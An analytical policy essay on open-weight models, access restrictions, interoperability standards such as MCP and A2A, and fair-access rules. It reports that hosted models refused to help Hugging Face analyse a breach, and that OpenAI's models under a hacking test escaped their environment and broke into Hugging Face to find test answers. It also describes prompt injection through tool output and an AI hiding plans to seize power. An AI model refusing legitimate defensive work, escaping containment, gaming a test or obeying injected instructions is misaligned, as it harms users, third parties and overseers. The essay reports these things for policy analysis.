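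OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest. Both were preparing to go public at valuations near $1 trillion, which depend on customers paying for closed models. A few days before the letter, David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The letter does not commit anyone to releasing a model, so OpenAI's signature is weak evidence against his accusation. OpenAI and Google both still keep their best models closed.

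### The break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights claimed that they help defenders, and a July attack on Hugging Face gave them a recent example. Hosted models refused to help analyse the attack, so the company's staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how the attacking agent got in through the system that processes datasets, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company detected the attack through its own AI-assisted monitoring.

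With GLM-5.2, Hugging Face's staff worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. No attacker data or stolen credentials had to leave the company. Hugging Face did not name the hosted models at first, but in a longer account it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

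OpenAI (2026) explained that its own models carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, were in an environment with no direct internet connection. They found a previously unknown software flaw, got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

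The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender at the worst moment, because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Brookings cites it for this point in arguing for open weights. Running a model locally also kept the records private, which even a vetted account with a hosted model would not have done.

But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an attack. Earlier admission to a trusted access programme might also have prevented the refusals. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, so the staff needed a good open model but did not need the best model to be open. They also had the hardware to run it, and a reader who commented on the disclosure asked what smaller organisations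 without that hardware were supposed to do.

The attackers were closed models whose developer had reduced their safeguards, so the incident is also not evidence of what criminals would do with open weights. It does support the signatories' warning that closed models can fail out of public view. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident, though OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally.

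### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether anyone can download those models, since the most dangerous one might be a secret model trained for the Chinese army.

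Amodei's second concern is cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that do not behave as people intend. Open weights may be riskier here, because developers can neither monitor them nor take them back. But barring American businesses from using them would not help much, because attackers are seldom legitimate American businesses. He would rather restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests before release. The tests would cover every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones from start-ups and universities. They would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so is in its interest too.

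Amodei agrees with the signatories about access and customer control, and about competition for at least some uses. He does not accept that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories' claim about safety was slightly weaker than the one he rejects. They wrote that AI safety "may depend on" letting more people test models.

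His main example is biology. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting a population would take years even if everything went well. He wants testing to settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but not how fast a country could distribute a vaccine. Officials would also still have to judge how much help is acceptable.

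Amodei does not explain what should happen to an open model that fails the test. The maker of a closed model could add safeguards and try again, but users of an open model could remove such safeguards. A single test for everyone might therefore keep the strongest open models off the market without a formal ban. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer, and would rely on testing to determine whether they do.

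Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has already matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newest test networks. If Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general sale without safeguards, applying the same standard to Kimi would presumably have stopped Moonshot from publishing its weights, provided China had agreed to enforce that standard.

### How much evidence a restriction needs

Ben Brooks had objected to this kind of precaution a year earlier, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He also thinks risk estimates should account for experts' confidence as well as the likelihood and severity of harm. Brooks cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that AI's effect on the balance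 between attackers and defenders was still unclear.

Others besides developers can also prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair flaws, and firms that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests. Brooks fears that a focus on safeguards inside the model will favour closed developers. They control who uses their models, so they can comply with licensing and liability rules that open developers cannot meet. Everyone else would then depend on a few companies for an essential technology, which he calls "digital feudalism". By August 2025 developers had shared about 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. Closed models allow much less adaptation.

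Brooks and Amodei agree more about testing than their conclusions suggest. Brooks would accept a rule that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations, share the results with government testers and document their reasons for releasing a model. But when the results are uncertain, Brooks would let the release go ahead, while Amodei does not want anyone to assume in advance that it is safe.

The evidence on hacking has changed since Brooks wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. AISI's tests on simulated networks and the intrusion at Hugging Face would count as the firm evidence he asked for, at least about what models can do. The evidence on biology is thinner, so his rule would favour release there, even though a mistake could be much worse. When the evidence is uncertain, experts may have underestimated a danger as well as exaggerated it, and publishing weights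 can't be undone.

### Waiting for the first disaster

Scott Alexander would accept some harm before asking for restrictions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he describes himself as neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, but sees little point in using political influence to ban them now. He argues that people dislike preparing for a disaster, then react strongly, or too strongly, after one. He therefore thinks campaigners should press for early action only where it would be too late to act after the first disaster.

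A superintelligent AI that wanted to seize power would be such a case, because it would hide its plans until it was ready. Hacking would not be, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open models, governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. Alexander thinks bioterrorism is scarier but would probably follow the same course as hacking. Most past attempts at it have failed, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a small attack to frighten governments into action before a huge one becomes possible.

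He names the main weakness himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If attempts happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, and the interval lasts *T* years, the chance of at least one attempt in the interval is

1 − exp(−*rT*).

With one attempt every two years and an interval of one year, the chance is only 39%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. Two attempts a year would raise the chance to 86%. Investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used AI. Even without a biological attack, he expects hacking to do enough damage to get people's attention.

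A late ban also could not remove the models people already have. It could only stop stronger ones from appearing, and an American ban would not be enough to do that because the strongest open models come from China. Events since July have not yet tested Alexander's prediction about governments. AI-assisted attacks have become more common in Britain, but they have done far less damage than he describes.

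Alexander also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone and prepare. Nathan Lambert relies on the same lag, which he calls "our natural buffer" in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, and he warns there that releasing the weights of a model far ahead of all others would be seriously risky. Their position is compatible with a defender-first window. Brooks, however, objects to keeping open models behind the frontier at all.

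### Who pays for open models

Somebody has to pay for training, and a developer that releases its weights lets competitors sell its work unless the licence forbids it. Lambert discussed this with Dean Ball in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* in March 2026, as the Pentagon was formally labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Ball called open weights an "insurance policy" against a government that wants to control how people use AI. Foreign officials had told him they feared that an American president might switch off public services that ran on American closed models. The Fable 5 directive made that fear look reasonable three months later.

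Insurance of this kind is hard to sell, because someone who pays nothing can download the same weights as someone who paid for them. Some companies give away one product to sell more of another that goes with it, as Nvidia does with models and chips. Lambert doubts this will work if a model's cost approaches a trillion dollars. Nvidia's planned $26 billion comes to about $5.2 billion a year. That might pay for one or two frontier models annually at today's prices, but it also has to cover researchers, data centres and developer support.

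Glenn's *Build an American Third-Path for AI* proposes two more sources of funding. The US government could sign multiyear contracts with competing groups of developers and pay them as they release models that meet agreed targets. Developers could also license weights to approved companies and universities for an annual fee. These customers could run and adapt the model themselves but not pass it on. When its successor came out, the developer would release the model to everyone, unless tests had found it too dangerous. The table compares these ideas with the ones Lambert and Ball discussed.

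| Who pays | Why they might | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | More models in use mean more chip sales | They can stop when their interests change |
| Philanthropists | To support research and wider access | The Allen Institute for AI, where Lambert then worked, has around $100 million, far too little for a frontier model |
| A group of large companies | Each gets a model it could not afford alone | It would take years to organise, and others could use the result without paying |
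| Sovereign wealth and pension funds | To avoid dependence on one country | Lambert and Ball expect a joint project to produce worse AI |
| A government, through contracts | To give its citizens and businesses a domestic alternative | Funding depends on politics |
| Licensed users | Predictable costs and control of their data | A licence cannot physically stop a user from copying the weights |

Public spending so far is small. Glenn reports that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia have together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for open scientific models, about 3% of what Nvidia plans to spend in an average year. Glenn's licensing scheme looks like a more realistic source of income, since Moonshot already requires large hosts of K3 to sign an agreement. But during the paid period only approved customers would have the weights, so the model would not yet be open in the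 sense the letter's signatories use.

### Ball's warning about state provision

By July, Ball was working for OpenAI as head of strategic futures and sounded much less favourable. In remarks about K3 that onusoz (2026) reposted, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress by discouraging investment. He also thought a world dominated by them would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. He wrote that when he worked in government, "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster, had lobbied him to support a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

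Lambert accepts that cheap open models reduce what closed laboratories can charge, which leaves them less profit to put into the next model and makes investors less willing to fund them. He considers this good on balance, because society gets more time to deal with new abilities and more organisations have a say in how AI develops. He was gloomier in March, when he told Ball that AI could not sustain itself economically if everything were open. Palladium shares Ball's worry and adds that weaker American laboratories could lose the United States its military lead.

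Thompson thinks the leading laboratories can still make money. He imagines three suppliers that can each produce ten units of a product, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If customers want 25 units at a price of $20, the first supplier earns $10 on each unit, the second earns $5 and the third earns nothing. Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably produce frontier-quality answers more cheaply than almost anyone else, so they could profit even if rival models were free to download. But those profits also have to pay for training. If prices fall, the laboratories may survive but invest less, which would be enough to support Ball's first argument.

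In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) attacks both arguments. He reasons that free substitutes are no threat if customers will keep paying for the best models, and that if they will not, the best models were not worth the price. This overlooks how long customers will pay. A laboratory might recover its costs with a one-year lead but lose money with a three-month lead, even if customers valued the model equally in both cases.

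Stout is more convincing about communism. Companies can supply a good that everyone uses freely, and many pay programmers to work on Linux, an open-source operating system, because their own products run on it. But Linux grew from many small contributions, while a frontier model needs billions of dollars before anyone can use it. Private companies may therefore supply fewer open models than society would benefit from, and governments may step in. They could buy models from competing developers, as Glenn suggests, without running an AI service of their own.

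Investment has not visibly collapsed. OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models within four months of K3, though they must have committed much of the money earlier. K3 is a poor example of state provision because, according to Glenn, Moonshot was finishing a funding round that valued it at $30 billion and preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong.

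## The case for open standards and its limits

An open standard connects a model to other products without releasing its weights or giving up its safeguards. Supporters think it can still spread power, because a customer who can easily leave a supplier has less to fear from it. If they are right, standards could ease the contest over access somewhat without giving everyone the ability to break into networks.

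A customer that is refused a model loses an amount *D* by having to use the next-best model and an amount *S* by having to move its work there. Its total loss is *D* + *S*. Open standards can greatly reduce *S* but do not change *D*.

### What it costs to leave a supplier

Companies connect AI models to their email, customer records, code and accounts. Each connection needs software, called a connector, that translates between the model and the tool. Suppose a company uses 3 models and 40 tools, and every maker has its own format. Each model then needs a separate connector for each tool, for a total of 3 × 40 = 120. If all the makers follow one protocol, each model and each tool needs only one connector, for a total of 3 + 40 = 43. Adding a fourth model would take 40 more connectors without the shared protocol, but only one with it.

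With only one model, the totals are 40 and 41, so a company that never changes supplier saves nothing by this count. The saving comes from using a second model or replacing the first.

Being able to switch suppliers at low cost saves money even for a company that stays, because it limits how much its supplier can charge. Suppose a connector takes a programmer one day and costs $1,000, and testing a new model costs $10,000. Leaving a supplier costs $50,000 without a shared protocol and $11,000 with one. If the company plans two years ahead, its supplier could charge up to $25,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the company would gain by leaving. With the protocol, the supplier could charge only $5,500 a year more.

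Switching costs include more than connectors. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI changing how programs reached GPT-3.5, which left hundreds of applications facing costly migrations. These customers had to pay even though they had not chosen to change suppliers, because OpenAI controlled the interface.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, standardises how models connect to tools. *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the current specification, divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot or a code editor. It holds the conversation, communicates with the model and controls permissions. A server offers tools or data, such as a weather service or a company's files. The host creates a separate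 client for each server, and that client carries messages between the host and the server.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the weather in New York. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a similar example, and the exchange runs as follows:

1. **Connection.** The client may ask the server which versions and features of the protocol it supports. It can also skip this step, because every request carries the protocol version, the name of the application and the features the client can handle.
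2. **Listing.** The client requests a list of tools. The server returns one called "get_weather", with a description in ordinary English and a note that it needs a location.
3. **Choosing.** The host shows the list to the model along with the person's question. The model picks the tool and fills in "New York".
4. **Calling.** The client sends the call to the server, ideally after the person has had a chance to refuse it. The server looks up the weather and replies that it is 72°F and partly cloudy.
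5. **Answering.** The host passes the result to the model, which writes the reply.

If the server needs more input first, such as a username or a confirmation, it requests that input in its response. The client then repeats the call with the input attached.

The way a client connects to a server changed on 28 July 2026. Granados (2026) compares the old and new versions in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. In the old version, the client had to introduce itself, wait for the server to list its features and then confirm that it was ready. The server could also issue a session number for the client to quote in every later request. A large service runs on many machines, and a request failed if it reached one that did not recognise the number. Now any machine can handle any request. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, gives the model a reference number to pass back.

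The weather service's server does not depend on which company's model chose its tool, so it keeps working if the chatbot's maker replaces Claude with GPT or Kimi. But the server can identify the application calling it, and its owner can still refuse that application's requests.

In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so this is not a count of users. Actual use is easier to see at individual companies. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, told the project that agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks) now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls MCP the "de facto standard" for communication among AI services.

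### Agents, instructions and requests

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets one company's agent give work to another's. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an agent publishes a card listing its skills, its address and how to log in. A second agent reads the card and sends a message, and the first either answers at once or opens a task. The task can pause for more information or a login before it is completed, fails or is cancelled. The agent that assigned the work sees the results but not the other agent's reasoning, memory or tools.

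A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims the backing of more than 150 organisations, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all support A2A in their cloud services. But Rijo reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The protocol also does not define a standard directory, so it leaves open how agents should find one another beyond a known web address. A company that ran the most popular directory could gain the kind of power over agents that Google has over websites.

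Agent Skills is a standard for giving AI agents written instructions. Each skill is a folder with a text file that explains how to do a particular job, plus any scripts or reference material the agent needs. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT, can use skills, and people have published a million of them. A company can move its skills to another model by copying the folders, though it would have to check that the new model follows them as well as the old one did.

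Programs also need a way to send requests to the model itself, and many providers have copied OpenAI's format for this. In October OpenAI contributed Open Responses, a specification based on its own interface, to an industry foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) expects developers to be able to write a request once and run it with different providers after "minimal translation". This standard bears most directly on changing models. It's also the hardest to make complete, because model developers compete by adding features that their rivals lack.

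### Who controls the standards

Open Responses, Agent Skills, MCP and A2A now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation. By late October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from three projects to ten and had 305 member organisations, according to a second announcement it published (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

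Companies work together here even though their countries restrict each other's access to models and chips. Huawei and Ant Group are members, and Alibaba has contributed a system for running agents in isolation. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to Chinese developers, but they can implement MCP without its permission.

The US government also takes part. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reported that May's new members included public-sector bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the testing centre CAISI, joined as an associate member in the autumn and has its own programme on agent standards. So far the government has influenced these standards mainly through membership and security advice, but it has used orders and private requests to influence who gets the models.

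The largest companies are well placed to steer the foundation. InfoQ (2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Bloomberg, Cloudflare and Google in the foundation's top tier of members, alongside the three founders. David Nalley, who chairs the governing board, is a director at Amazon Web Services, as his update (*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, 2026) shows. MCP's lead maintainer works for Anthropic. Anthropic says engineers from several companies will maintain Agent Skills "as individuals", though those companies will still employ them.

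Even a routine technical change can shift power between companies. MCP has a feature called sampling, which lets a server use the user's own model to generate text. A small toolmaker could use it to offer AI features without buying access to a model. In July the maintainers marked sampling for retirement. It will work for at least another year, but they advise against using it in new products. Nothing in the release suggests a commercial motive, but toolmakers who relied on sampling will need their own model or an account with a company that sells access to one.

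Open standards limit how far this steering can go. Anyone can use Agent Skills or contribute to it without joining the foundation, and a group that disliked a new version of a standard could keep using the old one. But the group's software would gradually become less compatible with that of everyone who had moved on, so a dominant firm can get its way without a formal veto. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who has written about open source for decades, calls MCP's new home "at least a partial guarantee of its independence", which seems about right.

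### Memory as the new lock-in

In *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) make the fullest argument for relying on standards. They expect models to become so similar that companies will compete mainly over context, meaning the conversations, documents, code and preferences that help a model serve a particular person. They compare a model without context to a borrowed phone, which may be powerful but has none of your contacts or messages. As people use an assistant, it collects more context and gives better answers, which attracts more users and makes it harder for existing ones to leave.

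Companies strengthen this effect by building AI into products people already use, as Google does with Gemini in its office software. They also give assistants a lasting memory. A person who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about their work and health would have to start again with Claude, even if the two models were equally good and cost the same.

MCP lets programs read only the data that a service such as Slack chooses to share. Moure and colleagues report that Salesforce, which owns Slack, was restricting access for Glean, a company that searches across workplace software, while launching a competing product. Atlassian and Notion were doing the same. Meta used people's Facebook and Instagram history to personalise its own chatbot but did not give other developers the full profile. In mid-2025 OpenAI did not let developers read a user's ChatGPT memories, even if the user agreed.

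The essay therefore asks for more than protocols. Large platforms and AI developers would have to share a user's data, free of charge, with any accredited developer the user chose. Memory would become a separate service that people could take from one assistant to another. Rules would also limit how companies used the data, such as a ban on using intimate conversations to target advertising. People could edit or delete what an assistant remembered about them.

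Some kinds of memory are technically easy to make portable. A memory such as "is vegetarian" is a line of text that any model can read, and O'Reilly notes that groups including Letta and Nous Research are already working on portable memory. Deciding what belongs to the user is harder. A person clearly has a claim to a document they uploaded, but a company may argue that it created the profile it inferred from five years of clicks. Making memory portable also makes it easier to steal, since an app that tricked someone into approving one request could obtain their whole history.

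O'Reilly has since described a trend that would make switching suppliers harder. In a 2026 article, he reports the developer Drew Breunig's point that each new frontier model has more of its behaviour built into the weights and less of it set by instructions that outsiders can read and change. Customers can copy their instructions to another supplier, but not the behaviour built into weights they have never held.

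The essay's prediction that context, "not raw model power", will decide the commercial race is too strong for 2026. It fits office work, where several models are good enough and an assistant that has the company's context is more useful than a slightly better one without it. But raw model power still matters in network security, where GPT-6 Astra broke into a test network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Organisations lobbied for Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, so portable memory would not have changed their minds.

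### What the web and open banking show

Supporters of open standards often point to the internet. Konwinski stresses that its openness was not inevitable, since telecom and computing companies had good reason to prefer a closed system. Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let separate networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. People could then start a business online without the network owner's permission.

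O'Reilly tells a similar story about the mid-1990s, when Netscape and Microsoft each hoped to control the web by making both browsers and the servers that sent out pages. Apache, a free server program that anyone could extend, became far more popular than either company's server. O'Reilly concludes that a market stays open when people can easily swap one component for another, regardless of how each one is licensed. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are repeating the mistake of building everything into one product.

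Microsoft's Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the browser market by the early 2000s, largely because it came with Windows. Web standards did not prevent that dominance, but they made it easier to end. Most pages worked in any browser, so people could move to Firefox and later Chrome, though some sites written specially for Internet Explorer did not work elsewhere.

Google then became dominant itself. Moure and colleagues acknowledge that it leads in both browsers and email, although both rest on open protocols. Email also shows how a small gap in a standard can make it harder to switch providers. Gmail users can write to anyone and leave whenever they like, but they cannot take their gmail.com address with them. An assistant's memory could make switching harder in the same way if users cannot take it with them.

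Brookings argues that the big platforms used openness "as a ladder for themselves" and withdrew it once they were dominant. AI companies have a similar incentive. Giving away MCP makes Claude more useful by letting more tools work with it, but gives Anthropic no reason to open Claude itself.

Like PGP, Apache was far cheaper to build and run than a frontier model. Web standards let Apache work with every browser, but it succeeded because somebody could afford to build a good alternative. O'Reilly's *Protocols and Power* compares today's subscription services to a railway with a central hub, and a more open market to a network of roads, made up of open-weight models linked by shared standards. Without open-weight models, the standards would only make it easier to switch between subscription services.

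Open banking is a closer comparison in one respect, because it involves data that companies would rather keep. If a customer agrees, the European Union law PSD2 requires banks to give licensed companies free, immediate access to the customer's account data and to let them make payments. A company gets a licence by showing that it can protect the data. In the United States, banks and technology companies share data through an industry standard called FDX, which includes security requirements.

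Moure and colleagues point out that banking records are much more uniform than AI context. Every bank can list a payment's date, amount and payee, but there is no agreed way to describe a coding project or a person's taste in writing. Regulators would have to define a core set of data first. The essay shows how the banking rules work but gives no evidence that they led customers to change banks more often, so it supports the design better than the promised effect on competition.

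Banks have also resisted open banking. *Protocols and Power* names Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, as a critic of it in the United States. His bank has since joined the Agentic AI Foundation. The two positions are compatible, because a company can want open access to other people's systems and still dislike sharing its own data.

Open banking lets a customer take their records to another bank, which is useful only if that bank accepts the customer. Open banking does not oblige it to. Similarly, neither MCP nor portable memory would have made OpenAI keep supplying Cursor. A duty to serve would have to come from a law or a contract.

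### More connections, more ways in

An assistant that can read email, search files and make payments can do more damage than one that only talks. The NSA's guidance on MCP covers problems including weak access controls, poor approval procedures and limited records of agents' actions. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* notes the warning in MCP's own specification about "arbitrary data access and code execution paths". The protocol cannot enforce consent or privacy by itself, so companies have to build those protections into their products.

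Models add a security problem that ordinary software does not have, because an attacker who controls a tool's output can hide instructions in the text the model receives. A web page might contain instructions to search the user's files for passwords and send them somewhere. MCP's design keeps servers separate, so that a weather service cannot read the whole conversation or access a payroll system. But the model receives output from both, and misleading output from one may cause it to misuse the other. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call, and people who have to approve dozens of calls a day tend to stop reading them.

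The risk grows with the number of connections. If each one had an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, a company with 5 would have about a 5% chance of at least one compromise, and a company with 40 would have about a 33% chance. Private connectors have flaws too, and 120 of them would be harder to check than 43. One design flaw in a shared protocol can affect everyone who uses it, but a single correction can also protect them all. For example, the July version of MCP fixed a flaw that could cause an application to misidentify the login service it was using.

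Easy switching can also weaken safeguards. When a provider closes an attacker's account, the attacker can connect the same hacking tools to another model with little extra work. British officials have described attackers combining ready-made tools with cheap open models. Easy switching could also help a developer that relaxed its rules win customers from stricter ones, so safety would depend more on the least careful developer. Open standards are still far less risky than publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because each developer keeps control of its own weights.

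### A company that lost Fable 5

A hypothetical software company in Toronto that began using Fable 5 on its release day, 9 June 2026, and connected it to 40 tools would have lost access under the US directive on the evening of Friday 12 June. After only three days, it would have had little time to become dependent on the model. The order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company could have returned to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, without changing supplier or needing a new standard.

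A broader order that cut the company off from all of Anthropic's models would have been a real test of open standards, because the company would have had to move everything to another supplier. The table shows how far today's standards would help with such a move, although Open Responses and Agent Skills joined the foundation only in October.

| Part of the system | What standards would save | What the company would still face |
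|---|---|---|
| Connections to 40 tools | The same MCP servers would work with the new model | New logins and permissions |
| Written instructions | It could copy its skill folders | Testing whether the new model follows them |
| Its own programs' requests | Most would work if both suppliers supported Open Responses | Rewriting anything that used special features of Claude |
| Memory and past conversations | Little, without an agreed format | Exporting what it could and rebuilding the rest |
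| The model's ability | Nothing | Using the next-best model it could get |

Without MCP, one programmer writing a connector a day would have finished 12 of the 40 by the end of June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so the company would have done better to wait. With MCP, it could have connected another model on Monday morning and spent the week testing it. Standards would have reduced a 19-day shutdown to a few days of disruption, at least for ordinary programming, where *D* is small.

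A company that needed Fable 5's particular strengths would have been worse off. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went to only about 20 approved customers on 26 June, and Kimi K3 was not public until July. The company could have connected its tools to GPT-5.5 within hours, but that was an older model from another American supplier, and the Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter too.

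The company would have needed a model outside the US government's control, such as an open-weight model on its own machines, to be safe from a second letter. MCP would have made such a model much easier to use, because the same 40 servers would have worked with it. The best candidate in June was probably GLM-5.2, but the company would still have had to find the chips to run it.

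## Rules for fair access without full openness

A government or an industry could introduce rules that require suppliers to accept customers, which open standards do not do. Developers would keep their weights private but lose some of their freedom to refuse customers, slow their service or drop them. Several such rules have been proposed, and they differ in which customers they would help and when.

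A hypothetical company in Ghent, Belgium, with 30 employees can serve as a test. Its software manages patient records in a few dozen hospitals. When Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the company wants to use the model to find flaws in its code before attackers do, but it has no invitation to join Project Glasswing. Without new rules, it would have to wait until August for a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos, and until 6 October, 182 days after the announcement, to apply to use the model directly.

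### A duty to treat similar customers alike

*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), a Brookings article, proposes a law against unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. Wheeler once chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and broadband companies. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) contains a draft of such a law, with its main clause taken from the Communications Act of 1934.

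Under the draft, a developer would have to offer the same terms to all "similarly situated" customers, including its own products and companies it has invested in, though it could still charge more for a better service. It could not reserve scarce computing power for its partners or charge customers for switching to another model. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

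The principle dates back to at least 1846, when Samuel Morse's telegraph company adopted the rule that "the first to come shall be first served", with an exception for government messages in great emergencies. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a Senate subcommittee that New York wrote the idea into law in 1848, and that Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone". In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not discriminate against other companies' equipment on its network, which helped make answering machines, fax machines and modems possible.

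This duty addresses the second step of the argument, that a few parties decide who has the best models. Those parties would still own the models but could no longer choose customers to suit their other businesses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of business spending on API access to models in 2025, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. The two warn that although the leader may change every few months, each one could behave like a monopolist while it leads.

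Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, which got no more than five days' notice. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Cursor's case is harder because OpenAI said it could not trust Cursor's new owner to keep to its terms, and a court would have to decide whether that put Cursor in a different situation from other coding companies.

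The draft's main weakness is the phrase "similarly situated". One telegram is much like another, but a request to find security flaws may be harmless from one customer and dangerous from the next. The draft lets developers act against fraud and security threats, but it has no explicit exception for a competitor that wants to distil the model, so a developer that refused one would have to defend the refusal as reasonable.

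The American precedent is also weaker than its long history suggests. ICLE (2025), a think tank that favours lighter regulation, notes that a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's rules requiring broadband companies to treat internet traffic equally. Ramzanali and Rajan therefore prefer a new statute to a regulator's existing powers. Congress could let the FCC or the Federal Trade Commission enforce it, and let states and injured customers sue. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bans similar behaviour by large platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

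The company in Ghent would gain little from this duty in April. It could not claim to be in the same position as Microsoft or JPMorganChase. It would have had a complaint if Anthropic had admitted an American hospital-software company of the same size, since the draft does not limit protection to Americans. But a lawsuit could easily outlast the model's time on sale. The duty would be more useful after October, when it could stop Anthropic from giving an approved small customer slower service than a favoured one.

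### Published criteria, reasons and an appeal

Writing for RUSI, Hurel asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what those denied access can do about it. She accepts that standards bodies work slowly, so she would start with a shared vocabulary for kinds of access and published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and leave formal standards for later. In 2024, Kembery and colleagues had already asked developers to publish the conditions under which they would widen access, withdraw it, or withhold a model altogether.

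Anthropic has since published criteria, but it still judges any new application from someone it has rejected. A stronger system might give the developer two weeks to decide and explain its decision, and an outside panel another 30 days to hear an appeal. The company in Ghent would have had an answer by 21 April and a final ruling by 21 May.

The result would depend on the criteria. If applicants qualified only when an attack on their software would threaten 100 million people, the company would be rejected, but it would know why and could ask a hospital association to submit a joint application for many small suppliers. If the criterion was how badly patients would suffer, the company might gain access more than four months before applications actually opened. People who know how to qualify also have less reason to look for another way to get access, so this arrangement weakens the fourth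 step as well as the second.

European law already has a procedure like this, but for regulators who want to examine a model. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the Office needs reliable information to judge whether a developer is meeting its obligations. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline.

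The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot watch the evaluation. In return, the developer can challenge an outside expert's independence. Before the Commission fines it, the developer can see the documents behind the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

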